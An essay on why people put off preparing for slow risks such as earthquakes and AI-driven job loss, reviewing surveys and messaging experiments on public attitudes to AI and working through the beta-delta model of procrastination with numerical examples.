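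The study was limited by its convenience sample, in which three-quarters of the respondents had been to college. Tang and Feng also asked all the questions at the same time, so they couldn't tell whether people's beliefs came before their preparation or after it. Someone who has already strapped down a bookcase may feel capable as a result. Preparing may also make people feel safer, which would hide any tendency for frightened people to prepare more. Other studies have had mixed results. Tang and Feng cite a review of 23 studies by Lindell and Perry, who concluded that people who perceived more risk tended to prepare more. They also cite a survey of 885 people in France in which perceived risk was associated with intentions to prepare but not with preparation. It seems that accepting a risk gives people some reason to prepare but usually isn't enough to get them to do it.

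If efficacy is the weak point, people need to hear what they can do, and what they hear has to be true. Theusch is right that he cannot control AI, and he would be right to reject a message telling him otherwise. He may be less right about his job, since a driver can save money or train for work that self-driving trucks would not replace, whatever AI companies do. People who feel helpless about AI as a whole may overlook what they can do about their own work. The most honest way to raise efficacy seems to be to separate the dangers and name an action that one person can take about one of them. Such an action is much harder to find for the danger of losing control of AI, partly because people are reluctant to act first when success depends on everyone else.

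### Expecting it to happen to other people

People are unlikely to use even a good remedy if they think the harm will miss them. Unrealistic optimism, which Paton and Buergelt blamed for some of the refusals in Auckland, may also affect how people think about AI and work. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release from 30 March, reports a survey of 1,397 adults, 800 of them employed. Seventy percent of the adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all.

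These answers are consistent with each other. If AI removed one job in ten, most workers would keep theirs, and a plumber has better grounds for confidence than a translator. Fewer openings is also a milder outcome than a job becoming obsolete. The figures can't show which individuals are underestimating their own risk. But 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities, so most workers in both groups seem to expect some other group to be affected. The gap is not closing quickly, either. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting fewer opportunities rose by 14 percentage points, while the share concerned about their own jobs rose by 9.

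Other people do feel at risk but avoid thinking about it. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises several defensive reactions to frightening messages that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953. People stop paying attention, turn against the speaker, or forget and play down what they heard. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to explain why warnings of extinction had not produced a mass movement about AI. The researchers argue that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to connect an AI takeover to their own experience. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, the messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and the messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group.

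Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation and wants to mobilise the public, so the paper is partly a campaign strategy. It is also dated. In November 2025 he and his colleagues put the share of people worried about losing control of AI at around 60% and saw no strong evidence that worry about catastrophe was growing. Ten months later Quinnipiac's figure for concern about human survival was 73%. The questions differ, so the true rise is uncertain. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown, which suggests that most people aren't avoiding the subject. Avoidance probably explains some people's silence about AI but not the general lack of preparation.

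### Making the risk feel near

Many campaigners assume that people will act once a danger feels close. This idea has some support in research on psychological distance, the sense that an event is far from oneself in time, place, likelihood or social connection. People tend to think of distant events in abstract terms, which makes it easy not to act on them.

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, found that people feel less empathy for future suffering than for present suffering. They asked 399 people to imagine a jogger called Mary breaking her ankle, either now or 25 years from now. People felt less distress about the future Mary, although they expected her to be in just as much pain. The difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). In another of the four experiments, people gave less to a charity that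 helped people in the future than to the same type of charity helping people now. Asking people to imagine the future suffering more vividly reduced the gap in empathy.

So we might expect people to respond more strongly to a danger that seems closer. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with AI, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. What they read differed only in the date given, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no timeline. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

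Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. If nearness were what mattered, the 2026 forecast should have raised it most. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecasts, reading one made people more concerned about technological unemployment. But according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), this did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

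Someone can read a date like "2026", however, without imagining anything. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went much further in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write a story in which a policy problem affects them personally. The system supplies an opening and suggests ways to continue sentences, which the writer can accept or ignore. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. Participants spent about six minutes writing about needing a specialist and waiting 14 months for one because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted a normal day.

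In both, some participants read a ready-made story on the same subject instead, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterwards everyone answered questions about how close the issue felt and what the government should do. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Effect of writing the personal story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
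| On closeness, compared with the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| On closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| On policy attitudes, compared with the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| On policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 71st percentile, while 0.16 would move them to about the 56th. The system brought both risks closer by almost the same amount, but attitudes clearly shifted only in the satellite experiment.

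A third set of experiments compared present dangers with distant ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but didn't distract them from present harms, which worried them much more throughout.

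Menon and Zhang tested nearness in time more cleanly than this comparison does, because they kept the harm the same and changed only the year. The comparison seems to support nearness, which seems at odds with their results, but biased hiring software and human extinction differ in much more than their dates. Biased hiring software has already harmed people whose names newspapers have printed, while human extinction has never happened. People may be responding less to how soon a harm will arrive than to how much evidence they have that it is real.

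### What might reconcile the results

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have raised worry because people found it easier to believe, though they did not test this explanation. In March 2024, a claim that AI could replace nurses and software engineers by 2026 must have struck many readers as absurd, and people can dismiss an absurd warning without feeling less secure. Some participants in the science funding experiment also refused to believe in a 14-month wait, and one person in the satellite experiment called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". But such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed most, so credibility can't explain the whole pattern.

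Familiarity seems to matter as well. Among people who knew little about science funding, writing the story did shift attitudes, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the ready-made story. Among people who knew more, it had almost no effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, saw a similar pattern with AI. They surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The size of the shift means little, because the audience was small and had chosen to hear the case, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers. The difference between newcomers and experts is more interesting,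 and it fits the results of the funding experiment.

Attitudes to familiar subjects may be harder to change because people have already made up their minds. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years, and that political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to science funding as in attitudes to satellite cybersecurity. A story that makes a familiar issue feel close then has to change an opinion people already hold. But the researchers did not control how fixed people's opinions were, and they increased the number of attitude questions from two to seven between the experiments. They found few signs that other differences explained the gap, but this explanation remains a plausible guess.

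For AI in December 2026, it would predict that warnings change fewer minds than they did three years ago. Pew's yearly figures are consistent with this. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52% in June 2026, despite major advances in the technology. The share has kept rising only among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55%. Most older people probably have an opinion about AI by now, and a more vivid scenario may just confirm it.

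These three sets of experiments measured worry, closeness and support for policies, but none measured preparation. That limit matters more here than any disagreement between them. The satellite experiment came closest, with questions labelled "action", but these asked whether people would vote against or oppose politicians who cut funding. Participants answered minutes after they finished writing, and nobody checked later whether they remembered. In their comments, some said the story had made them rehearse what they would do without satellites, and others noticed how much they relied on card and phone payments. Keeping some cash at home would be a sensible response, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone intended to do so.

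## Choosing when to start, and how present bias delays it

Someone who has decided to keep some cash at home, in case card payments stop working, still has to choose a day to go to the bank. Going tomorrow would be almost as good as going today, and the same will be true each day after that. Economists have a model of how someone who sincerely intends to act can keep delaying like this for years. It also helps to predict which tasks people will keep putting off, and the most likely are preparations for slow risks without a date.

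### The β-δ model

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the model in 1968 to study how much one generation cares about the next. David Laibson applied it to one person's problems with self-control in the 1990s, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, used it to explain procrastination. In the model, a person values the present and the future like this:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

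*t* is the current period, which could be a day. uₜ is how well off the person is in that period, with costs as negative numbers, and Uₜ is the value they now place on the current period and all later ones. The discount factor, δ, reduces value by a constant proportion for each further period of delay. If δ is 0.99 and a period is a day, each extra day takes off 1%. Present bias, β, reduces the value of every future period by the same proportion but doesn't affect the current one. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

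β reduces the weight of every future date equally, so it affects a choice between two dates only when one of them is today. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone who must do either seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Suppose her β is 0.8 and her δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. In February the seven hours feel like 5.6 and the eight like 6.4, so she chooses 1 April. When 1 April comes, the seven hours count in full and the eight still feel like 6.4, so she puts the work off and has to do an extra hour.

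Her behavior over a longer period depends on how well she predicts her own present bias. A naive person has a β below 1 today but believes it will be 1 from tomorrow on. A sophisticated person knows that her β will be the same tomorrow as it is today.

### A job that always looks better tomorrow

Suppose a homeowner in an earthquake zone can buy a valve that shuts off the gas in a strong earthquake. It costs $600 installed, and it would prevent a fire that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would do $100,000 of damage. On average the valve saves $1,000 a year, or $2.74 a day, so it pays for itself in about seven months. The owner accepts this and intends to buy the valve.

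If she is naive, she compares having the valve fitted today with having it fitted tomorrow, because she is sure that tomorrow she would go through with it. Call the cost *c* and the daily benefit *v*, which starts the day after fitting. As she sees it today, her two options are worth:

- Today: −c + β(δv + δ²v + δ³v + …)
- Tomorrow: −βδc + β(δ²v + δ³v + …)

The benefits from the day after tomorrow onwards appear in both lines and cancel out. What remains is a rule that O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, derived for a completely naive person, who acts today only if

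βδv ≥ c(1 − βδ).

The left side is the value she now places on the day of protection she would lose by waiting. The right side is how much smaller the cost feels if she pays it tomorrow instead of today. With a β of 0.8 and a δ close to 1, a day of protection is worth 0.8 × $2.74, or $2.19, and delaying the cost feels like saving 0.2 × $600, or $120, so she waits. The figures will be the same tomorrow, so she will wait again. She would act today only if the valve saved at least $150 a day, about 55 times what it actually saves.

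She never decides against the valve. Every day she would much rather have it fitted that day than never, and she would pay at once if told it was her last chance. After ten years of putting it off one day at a time, there is nearly a 10% chance that the house has burned.

### Why a large benefit barely helps

Present bias can lead the owner to put off even a measure with such a high return. If she discounts the future at about 5% a year, the valve's total savings are worth roughly $20,000 to her before we apply β. Fitting it today is then worth 0.8 × 20,000 − 600, or $15,400. Fitting it tomorrow is worth 0.8 × (20,000 − 2.74 − 600), or about $15,518. Waiting is therefore worth about $118 more, which is the $120 of relief minus the $2.19 of lost protection.

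Now make her more patient, so that she discounts at only 2.5% a year and the savings are worth about $40,000. Fitting the valve today is worth $31,400 and fitting it tomorrow is worth $31,518. The total has doubled and the gap is still $118. Caring more about the distant future makes her more convinced that she should have the valve, but gives her almost no reason to get it today. This seems to be why arguments about how much is at stake so often win agreement without producing any action. (A larger saving per day does help, but it has to be very much larger.)

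Now suppose she can't act tomorrow, because the only qualified fitter visits her town every two months. Missing today's visit would lose her 60 days of protection, which feel like $131 today. That is more than the $120 of relief, so she has the valve fitted. She would act today if the next chance were at least 55 days away, although neither the valve nor the earthquake risk has changed. Being able to do the job on any day is therefore part of the reason she puts it off.

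### What self-knowledge changes

A sophisticated person has the same preferences but makes different predictions. *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, a set of lecture notes by Sarver (2024), uses the example of a student who has four chances to write a term paper. The reward is the same each time, but the value of the time lost rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13 as the deadline approaches. The student's β is 0.5, and we can again ignore δ.

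Suppose a naive student has to write a paper, and the cost of writing it rises from 3 to 5, then 8, then 13 as she delays. Future costs feel half as large to her as present ones. At first she compares a cost of 3 now with 5 next time, which feels like 2.5, so she waits. Next time she compares 5 with 8, which feels like 4, and waits again. Then she compares 8 with 13, which feels like 6.5, and waits once more. She ends up writing the paper at a cost of 13, although each time she waited she expected to write it at the next opportunity.

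A sophisticated student works backwards. She can see that at the third opportunity she would put the paper off to the fourth. If she skips the second opportunity, she will therefore face the 13, which at that point feels like 6.5 and is worse than 5. So she knows she will write the paper at the second opportunity, and she skips the first because the later 5 feels like only 2.5, which is less than 3. She still procrastinates, but she ends up 2 worse off than if she had started at once, while the naive student ends up 10 worse off.

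The valve has no deadline, but similar reasoning applies. The sophisticated owner would accept a delay of up to 54 days, since 54 days of lost protection feel like $118, but would refuse one of 55. She would foresee an endless wait and prefer to act today, so in the model she has the valve fitted within about 54 days. The exact day depends on when she thinks she would act if she let today pass, which the theory doesn't determine. Sarver admits that the resulting alternating plans, in which people would act at one opportunity but not the next, look strange and may be unrealistic. The upper limit is the more useful result. A 54-day delay costs her $148 on average, while the naive owner loses $1,000 a year for as long as she waits.

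Most people are probably somewhere in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person partially naive if she knows she will be biased in the future but underestimates how much. They prove that any underestimate, however small, can lead to endless delay on some task. The valve is such a task. Suppose the owner's β is 0.8 and she believes it will be 0.81 in the future. Someone with a β of 0.81 would accept a delay of 51 days, so she expects to act within 52 days. That is less than the 54-day delay she would accept today, so she waits. When the expected day arrives, her β is still 0.8. She again expects to act within 52 days, so she waits again.

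It made sense for the homeowner with the unstable slope to wait for more information only if the chance of acting on bad news was high enough. A naive person always puts that chance at 100%. A partially naive person can be almost right about how strong her present bias is and still be wrong about whether she will do the job.

### Slow risks without a date

The owner would spend $600 without delay on a more immediate danger. Suppose she hears that there is a 1% chance of a storm tomorrow that would do $100,000 of damage, and that $600 of work today would prevent it. The work saves $1,000 on average, as much as the valve saves in a year, but waiting a day would lose all of it. With a β of 0.8, she values the saving at $800, which is more than the $600 cost, so she does the work.

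Preparing for a 1% risk is much easier to put off when the risk is spread over a year than when it falls on a single night, because each day carries only a tiny part of it. If the risk grows, a naive owner will eventually act, but not soon. With a β of 0.8, she waits until the chance of a fire reaches 0.15% a day, equivalent to 42% over a year.

Many dangers from AI are more like the earthquake than the storm, because there is no clear deadline for preparing. A translator may lose her clients one at a time over several years, and nobody can name the day by which she must start retraining. Waiting one more day makes little difference. If she accepts a forecast that her work will disappear, she has a reason to retrain, but no particular reason to enrol today.

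The result assumes that the owner can act on any day, that the job only has to be done once, and that its cost stays the same and falls entirely on the day she acts. It also assumes that she treats avoiding a small chance of a large loss as a steady saving of $2.74 a day. Real people don't notice such a saving. On almost every day without a valve, nothing happens, which probably makes waiting even easier. Fear can make her act sooner, because relief from it is immediate. If she lies awake worrying about fire and would pay $118 to sleep well tonight, a valve that ended the worry would be worth fitting today.

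O'Donoghue and Rabin describe endless delay as an artefact of their simple model. In practice, people face deadlines and may eventually notice that they never keep their promises to themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that this learning is slow and doesn't carry over from one situation to the next, so someone who has learned to file her taxes early may still put off buying the valve. They also show that having more tasks to choose from can make delay worse, which is a problem for anyone picking a first step.

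### How strong present bias is

For a long time, researchers measured present bias mainly by asking people to choose between payments at different dates. But people don't have to spend money when they receive it. Someone who turns down $50 today for $55 next week can still go out tonight on her savings, so her choice is weak evidence of how much she wants to enjoy herself now. Choices about when to do tedious work avoid this problem, because people feel the tedium while they work.

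Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, followed the same people as they made choices about real work, and ran a companion study with money. They found significant present bias in the choices about work but very little inconsistency in the choices about money.

Later reviews found the same difference on a larger scale. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In all of them, people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date, and usually received more in total if they left a larger share until later. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely, mainly depending on whether the reward was money. The researchers also found modest signs that studies with stronger present bias were more likely to be reported, and correcting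 for this reduced the difference between money and other rewards.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies that used a wider range of methods. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for things people consume.

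The most recent experiment also measured how well people foresee their own bias. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, paid people online to type strings of characters on three consecutive days. Participants chose how much to do at various rates of pay, either for the same day or for a later one, and predicted some of their future choices. All the money arrived on the third day, so doing the work later did not delay the pay.

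People chose 14% fewer tasks when the work had to be done the same day. They had predicted a 10% drop, so as a group they foresaw most of it. Depending on the statistical model, β for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79, and the β people expected of themselves was between 0.80 and 0.88. On average, people showed no significant present bias for money.

The analysis covers only 80 people, who earned about 35 pence a day for the typing, and the gap between actual and expected β was not statistically significant in the main model. About 60% of participants showed present bias about effort, so if people like the remaining 40% or so put off preparing, they do it for some other reason.

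These estimates make less difference to the naive owner than one might expect:

| β | Source of the estimate | Daily saving a naive owner needs before acting | Longest delay a sophisticated owner accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.938 | Money (Cheung and colleagues) | $40 | 14 days |
| 0.79 | Effort, upper estimate (Cerrone and colleagues) | $159 | 58 days |
| 0.75 | Rewards other than money (Cheung and colleagues) | $200 | 73 days |
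| 0.70 | Effort, lower estimate (Cerrone and colleagues) | $257 | 93 days |

The valve saves $2.74 a day, far less than any figure in the third column. A naive owner would put off installing it at any β below about 0.995, and a bias that slight is too weak for most experiments to detect. O'Donoghue and Rabin made the general point in 1999 that when a job takes money or effort up front, a tiny present bias can greatly harm naive people but only slightly harm sophisticated ones. The size of β matters mostly for the sophisticated owner, who would wait up to two weeks if the valve felt like spending money and up to two or three months if it felt like effort. It is some of both, since she has to find a fitter, compare prices and stay at home for the appointment.

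If the estimates from Cerrone and colleagues are roughly right, partly recognizing her own present bias would not get her to buy the valve. Someone with a β of 0.70 who expects 0.80 would put the valve off indefinitely, and so would someone with a β of 0.79 who expects 0.88. But typing for pennies over three days is very different from making a $600 purchase that can be put off for years, and no experiment has followed people for that long.

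### A test that came out backwards

If the theory is right, naive people should do unpleasant jobs later than sophisticated people with the same preferences, or at the same time. Cerrone and Lades (2017) tested this in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination* and found that naive people did them earlier.

Researchers asked students at Royal Holloway, University of London, to put letters into envelopes on one of three consecutive Tuesdays. The job was 20 letters on the first Tuesday, 35 on the second and 60 on the third, so it grew from about ten minutes to half an hour. One week after the last Tuesday, everyone who had done the job received £8, whichever date they had chosen. The researchers estimated each student's β from choices about money and asked whether the student was someone who delays things. Among students with a β below 0.95, they classified those who said yes as sophisticated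 and those who said no as naive.

Of the 125 students with usable data, 31 were sophisticated, 18 were naive, and the rest were not present-biased. Thirteen of the 18 naive students did the job on the first Tuesday, compared with 12 of the 31 sophisticated ones. Three sophisticated students never did it.

Cerrone and Lades suggest that habit could explain this. Among the sophisticated students, 97% said they had procrastinated in the past four months, compared with 56% of the naive ones. People may learn that they are procrastinators by procrastinating a great deal, and the habit may then outweigh the benefit of knowing about it. Cerrone and Lades did not test this idea directly.

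The result is probably less damaging to the theory than it looks. On average, the naive students expected to do the job at date 1.39 and did it at 1.44, where 1 is the first Tuesday and 3 the last. Their predictions were almost exactly right, although under the theory naive people should mispredict their own behavior. Choices about money are a poor guide to present bias about effort, so some of these students may have been punctual people who truthfully said that they don't delay things. The sophisticated students also had a somewhat lower average β, 0.65 compared with 0.75 for the naive students, whereas the theory compares people with the same β.

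Students may also have had too little reason to put off the envelopes. If only the number of letters mattered, a naive student would wait for the second Tuesday only if 35 letters next week felt less burdensome than 20 today, which requires a β below 0.57. Most students classified as naive were probably above that, so under the model they would finish on the first Tuesday. Including the trip to the laboratory, which was equally burdensome each week, would raise the threshold, but it is hard to know by how much.

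The experiment is better evidence against the common hope that admitting to procrastination helps people stop. The students who admitted it expected to do the job later than the others, and they did. In the theory, self-knowledge helps only if a person uses it to work out what waiting today will lead to, and a student can say "I always leave things late" without working that out.

### When the choice is simply difficult

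Another challenge is that the experiments with money may partly measure something other than present bias. People in these experiments typically demand a lot of extra money to wait a short time, and much less for each further month. Researchers often take this pattern as a sign of present bias, but Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, suspected that much of it came from the difficulty of working out what a delayed payment is worth.

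In one experiment, researchers gave 500 people ordinary choices between earlier and later payments, along with matching problems that involved no delay. In a matching problem, a person might have to value $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, which the researchers would pay immediately. The correct answer is about $31, however patient the person is. People nevertheless undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times, much as they did with real delays. When the researchers fitted the β-δ model to the answers to the matching problems, they got a β of 0.85, which would count as strong present bias in an ordinary experiment, even though these payments involved no delay.

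Other results supported this. People who made larger errors in the problems without delay tended to show the pattern more strongly with real delays. People who felt confident in their choices discounted at a nearly steady rate. The pattern also grew stronger when the researchers described payments or dates with awkward algebraic expressions.

Researchers sometimes test for present bias by offering people a choice between today and a later date, then moving both dates into the future by the same amount and checking whether they change their minds. Enke and colleagues found that difficulty does not distort estimates from this design, because the calculations are about equally hard both times. The effort experiments have a similar structure, since they compare work for today with the same work for another day. So the challenge seems serious for many of the older estimates based on money, but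 much less so for the finding that people shift tedious work away from today.

Difficulty itself could still delay preparation. The valve owner knew that protection was worth $2.74 a day because the example supplied the figure. Most people would have to weigh $600 against a small yearly chance of a very large loss without reliable numbers, and those who find this confusing may put it off. This is speculation, because Enke and colleagues studied how people value payments, not how they put off jobs. If it is right, these people would benefit from a neighbour or an official who has already done the sums, while more willpower would not help them much.

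### When a short horizon makes sense

The valve owner could afford $600, but for a household that can barely pay its bills, putting off the valve may be the right decision. *Present-Focused Behavior as a Rational Adaptation to Precarity* (Mitra, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) argues that people who often face sudden expenses or lost income learn to plan over shorter periods because their long-term plans keep failing.

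The researchers first simulated someone who starts a plan with a stock of money and a reward at the end. At each step, either the reward grows or an unexpected expense (a shock) reduces the stock. If the money runs out, the plan fails and the person gets no reward. When the chance of a shock was 5% at each step, the best plan was the longest one available, 1,000 steps, even for someone who started with little money. When the chance was 30%, the best length fell to about 570 steps for people with a large stock and about 270 for people with a small one. Frequent shocks, rather than a small stock alone, made shorter plans best, and they did more harm to people with little money.

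They then had people play a farming game in which crops differed in how long they took to pay and how risky they were. In some rounds, expenses exceeded the player's budget about a third of the time. Players moved towards crops that paid sooner when these shocks hit and towards slower ones when the shocks stopped. Unpredictable shocks had a stronger effect than predictable ones. A game can't show why poor people choose as they do, but the same players changed their behaviour as conditions changed, which would be surprising if impatience were a fixed trait.

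Suppose the valve owner has $600 and no other savings. Each month there is a 20% chance of a bill that she could cover with that money, and failing to pay it would cost her $500 in fees and lost work. Keeping the cash is worth $100 a month to her, while the valve would save $83, so she should keep the cash at least until she has built up a reserve. If she has worked this out and decided how large the reserve must be before she buys the valve, she is waiting deliberately.

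An owner who delays because she has no savings looks just like one who procrastinates. One way to tell them apart is to offer each of them a contract today to have the valve fitted and pay for it in three months. The procrastinator should be happy to sign, because she wouldn't have to pay now. The owner with no savings may well refuse, because she doesn't know whether she will have $600 to spare by then. In the terms of the model, her circumstances have given her something closer to a low δ than a low β, since she discounts everything beyond the next few months but gives no extra weight to today. People can refuse a contract for many other reasons, so a refusal suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it.

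A freelance translator who is losing work may be in a similar position. A two-year course could be her best investment, but it is a poor plan if one bad month would force her to drop out with no qualification. She might do better with a short course that she can finish before the next gap in her income.

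## Choosing a first step that gets done

The owner of the gas valve had only one thing to buy, so she only had to decide when, but most people who want to prepare have a list of things they could do. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin show that a longer list can make matters worse. People choose a task by its long-run value, but they do it today only if the harm from a day's delay outweighs the relief of leaving it until tomorrow (the rule that kept the valve owner waiting). A person can therefore choose a task because it is the most valuable in the long run, and keep planning to do it without ever doing it.

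### How a better plan displaces a good one

Suppose a translator worries that criminals will use AI to break into her accounts. She could set up two-step login, which would cost her $20 worth of time and save her an average of $6 a day in losses. She will replace all her equipment and accounts in a year, so the savings last 365 days if she acts today and 364 if she acts tomorrow. Her β is 0.8, she is naive about it, and she doesn't discount the future in any other way. Her options are worth:

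- Today: −20 + 0.8 × 6 × 365 = 1,732
- Tomorrow: 0.8 × (−20 + 6 × 364) = 1,731.2

She does it today, though only just. But suppose a colleague had told her that morning about a much more thorough job, with a separate work computer, a password manager and encrypted backups. It costs $600 and saves $20 a day. If she can do only one of the two jobs, the large one is worth:

- Today: −600 + 0.8 × 20 × 365 = 5,240
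- Tomorrow: 0.8 × (−600 + 20 × 364) = 5,344

Both figures are far above 1,732, so she stops considering the login. She plans the large job for tomorrow and does neither today. The totals shrink as the year passes, but doing the large job tomorrow always looks $104 better than doing it today. She does the small job only when 42 days of protection remain, because it then looks better to her than the large one. By then it gains her $232 instead of $2,170, so her colleague's advice, though sound, left her more than $1,900 worse off.

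O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, whatever options a person already has, adding some other option can lead them to put off acting if they are even slightly naive. This can't happen to someone who is fully sophisticated. In their example, a person has $10,000 of retirement savings in an account that pays 1%. She could easily move the money to an account paying 6%, but she may leave it where it is for years because she means to look for one that pays 6.2%.

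### Why important goals can wait longest

She might not have this trouble with $1,000, because she wouldn't think it worth searching for the extra 0.2%. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that people may put off important goals more than unimportant ones, and they show how with a small example. Task A costs nothing and yields 11 in every later period, while task B costs 40 and yields 20. The person is naive, with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.8. The table shows what each choice is worth to her as the benefits of both tasks grow:

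| Benefits of both tasks | A now | B now | Her plan if she waits one period | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.4 | 8 | A, worth 21.1 | A at once |
| Doubled | 52.8 | 56 | B, worth 57.6 | Nothing |
| Quadrupled | 105.6 | 152 | B, worth 134.4 | B at once |

Doubling the benefits makes B the better plan but doesn't make it urgent. Doubling them again does, so importance doesn't always cause delay.

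The effect requires a self-control problem, some naivety about it, and more than one option. If any one of these is missing, higher stakes make people more likely to act. The translator's delay depends on the same conditions. Without present bias, she would do the large job today, since it would be worth $6,700 today and $6,680 tomorrow. If she could foresee her own delays, she would tolerate a wait of at most seven days, so she would do the large job within about a week. If she had never heard of the large job, she would set up the login today.

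An emergency kit is complete when everything on the official list is in the cupboard, so there is a limit to how big a kit people will plan, however important they think it is. Other goals have no such limit, because a person can always do a little more for a little extra benefit. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that if those extra benefits eventually become tiny relative to the effort, a sufficiently patient person with any naivety at all will procrastinate. "Prepare for AI" looks like a goal of this kind, so someone who cares a great deal about the long run may plan to do it very thoroughly and never begin.

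### Doing the small task first

The translator could do both jobs. Whether this helps depends on how much the login would still save once she had done the large job. If it would still save the full $6 a day, the two decisions are separate. She sets up the login today, as she would if it were the only option, and keeps postponing the large job.

If the large job would make the login redundant, she skips the login. She is sure she will do the large job tomorrow, so she expects only one day's use from the login. That day is worth $4.80 to her, so she would accept a quick fix only if it cost less than that, and the login costs $20. A good first step for someone like her is therefore either very cheap or useful whether or not the rest of the plan happens.

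### What makes a task unpleasant enough to put off

The economic model takes as given how burdensome a task is. Psychologists have studied what makes a task feel burdensome, and *The Nature of Procrastination* (Steel, 2007) combined 691 correlations from 216 works. People procrastinated more on tasks they found unpleasant (a correlation of 0.40), and boredom, frustration and resentment mattered most. Impulsive people procrastinated more (0.41), and people who believed in their own abilities procrastinated less (−0.38). Procrastination had almost no correlation with perfectionism, which many people blame for their delays, or with intentions. Procrastinators planned to work about as hard as everyone else.

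Most of these studies relied on questionnaires, often filled in by students, and a correlation can't show whether unpleasantness causes delay or results from it. For example, someone who puts off her accounts for a year makes them more unpleasant to do. But some experimenters made tasks more boring or difficult and found that people delayed them longer, so unpleasantness probably also causes delay.

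Steel explains the pattern with temporal motivation theory, which he developed with Cornelius König. In its simplest form,

Utility = (E × V) / (Γ × D)

E is how strongly a person expects to succeed, V is how much she values the result, D is how long she must wait for it, and Γ is how sensitive she is to waiting. She does whatever has the highest utility at the moment. Steel's example is a student, Thomas Delay, whose essay is assigned on 15 September and due on 15 December. Seeing friends is enjoyable at once, so its utility stays the same all term. The essay's utility rises as D shrinks, and on 3 December it overtakes that of seeing friends, which leaves him 12 days to write.

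According to the formula, a translator who thinks she has a 30% chance of finishing a course and a 90% chance of finishing its first module would find the module three times as attractive as the course, if she valued both equally and they took equally long. In practice she probably values the module less, but its reward comes sooner.

Thomas starts writing because he has a deadline, but a slow danger with no set date doesn't give people one. Le Bouc and Pessiglione (2022), in *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, raise several objections to theories of this kind. The theories attribute delay to the reward being distant, but people also put off redeeming gift vouchers, which bring an immediate reward. They treat avoiding something unpleasant as equivalent to receiving a benefit, which makes procrastination much the same as impulsiveness, although research can separate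 the two traits. They also assume that people choose a time once, but people seem to decide again each day.

### Delay as a way to feel better

The psychologists Fuschia Sirois and Timothy Pychyl argue that people put off a task to escape the bad feelings it brings. *Lower metacognitive abilities predict procrastination* describes their account as one of the two most influential models in the field. For example, a translator opens the website of a retraining course, thinks about losing the work she has done for 20 years, and closes the page. She feels better immediately, and that relief may make her more likely to close it next time. This resembles the fear control in Witte's model, except that the translator may avoid a remedy she believes in.

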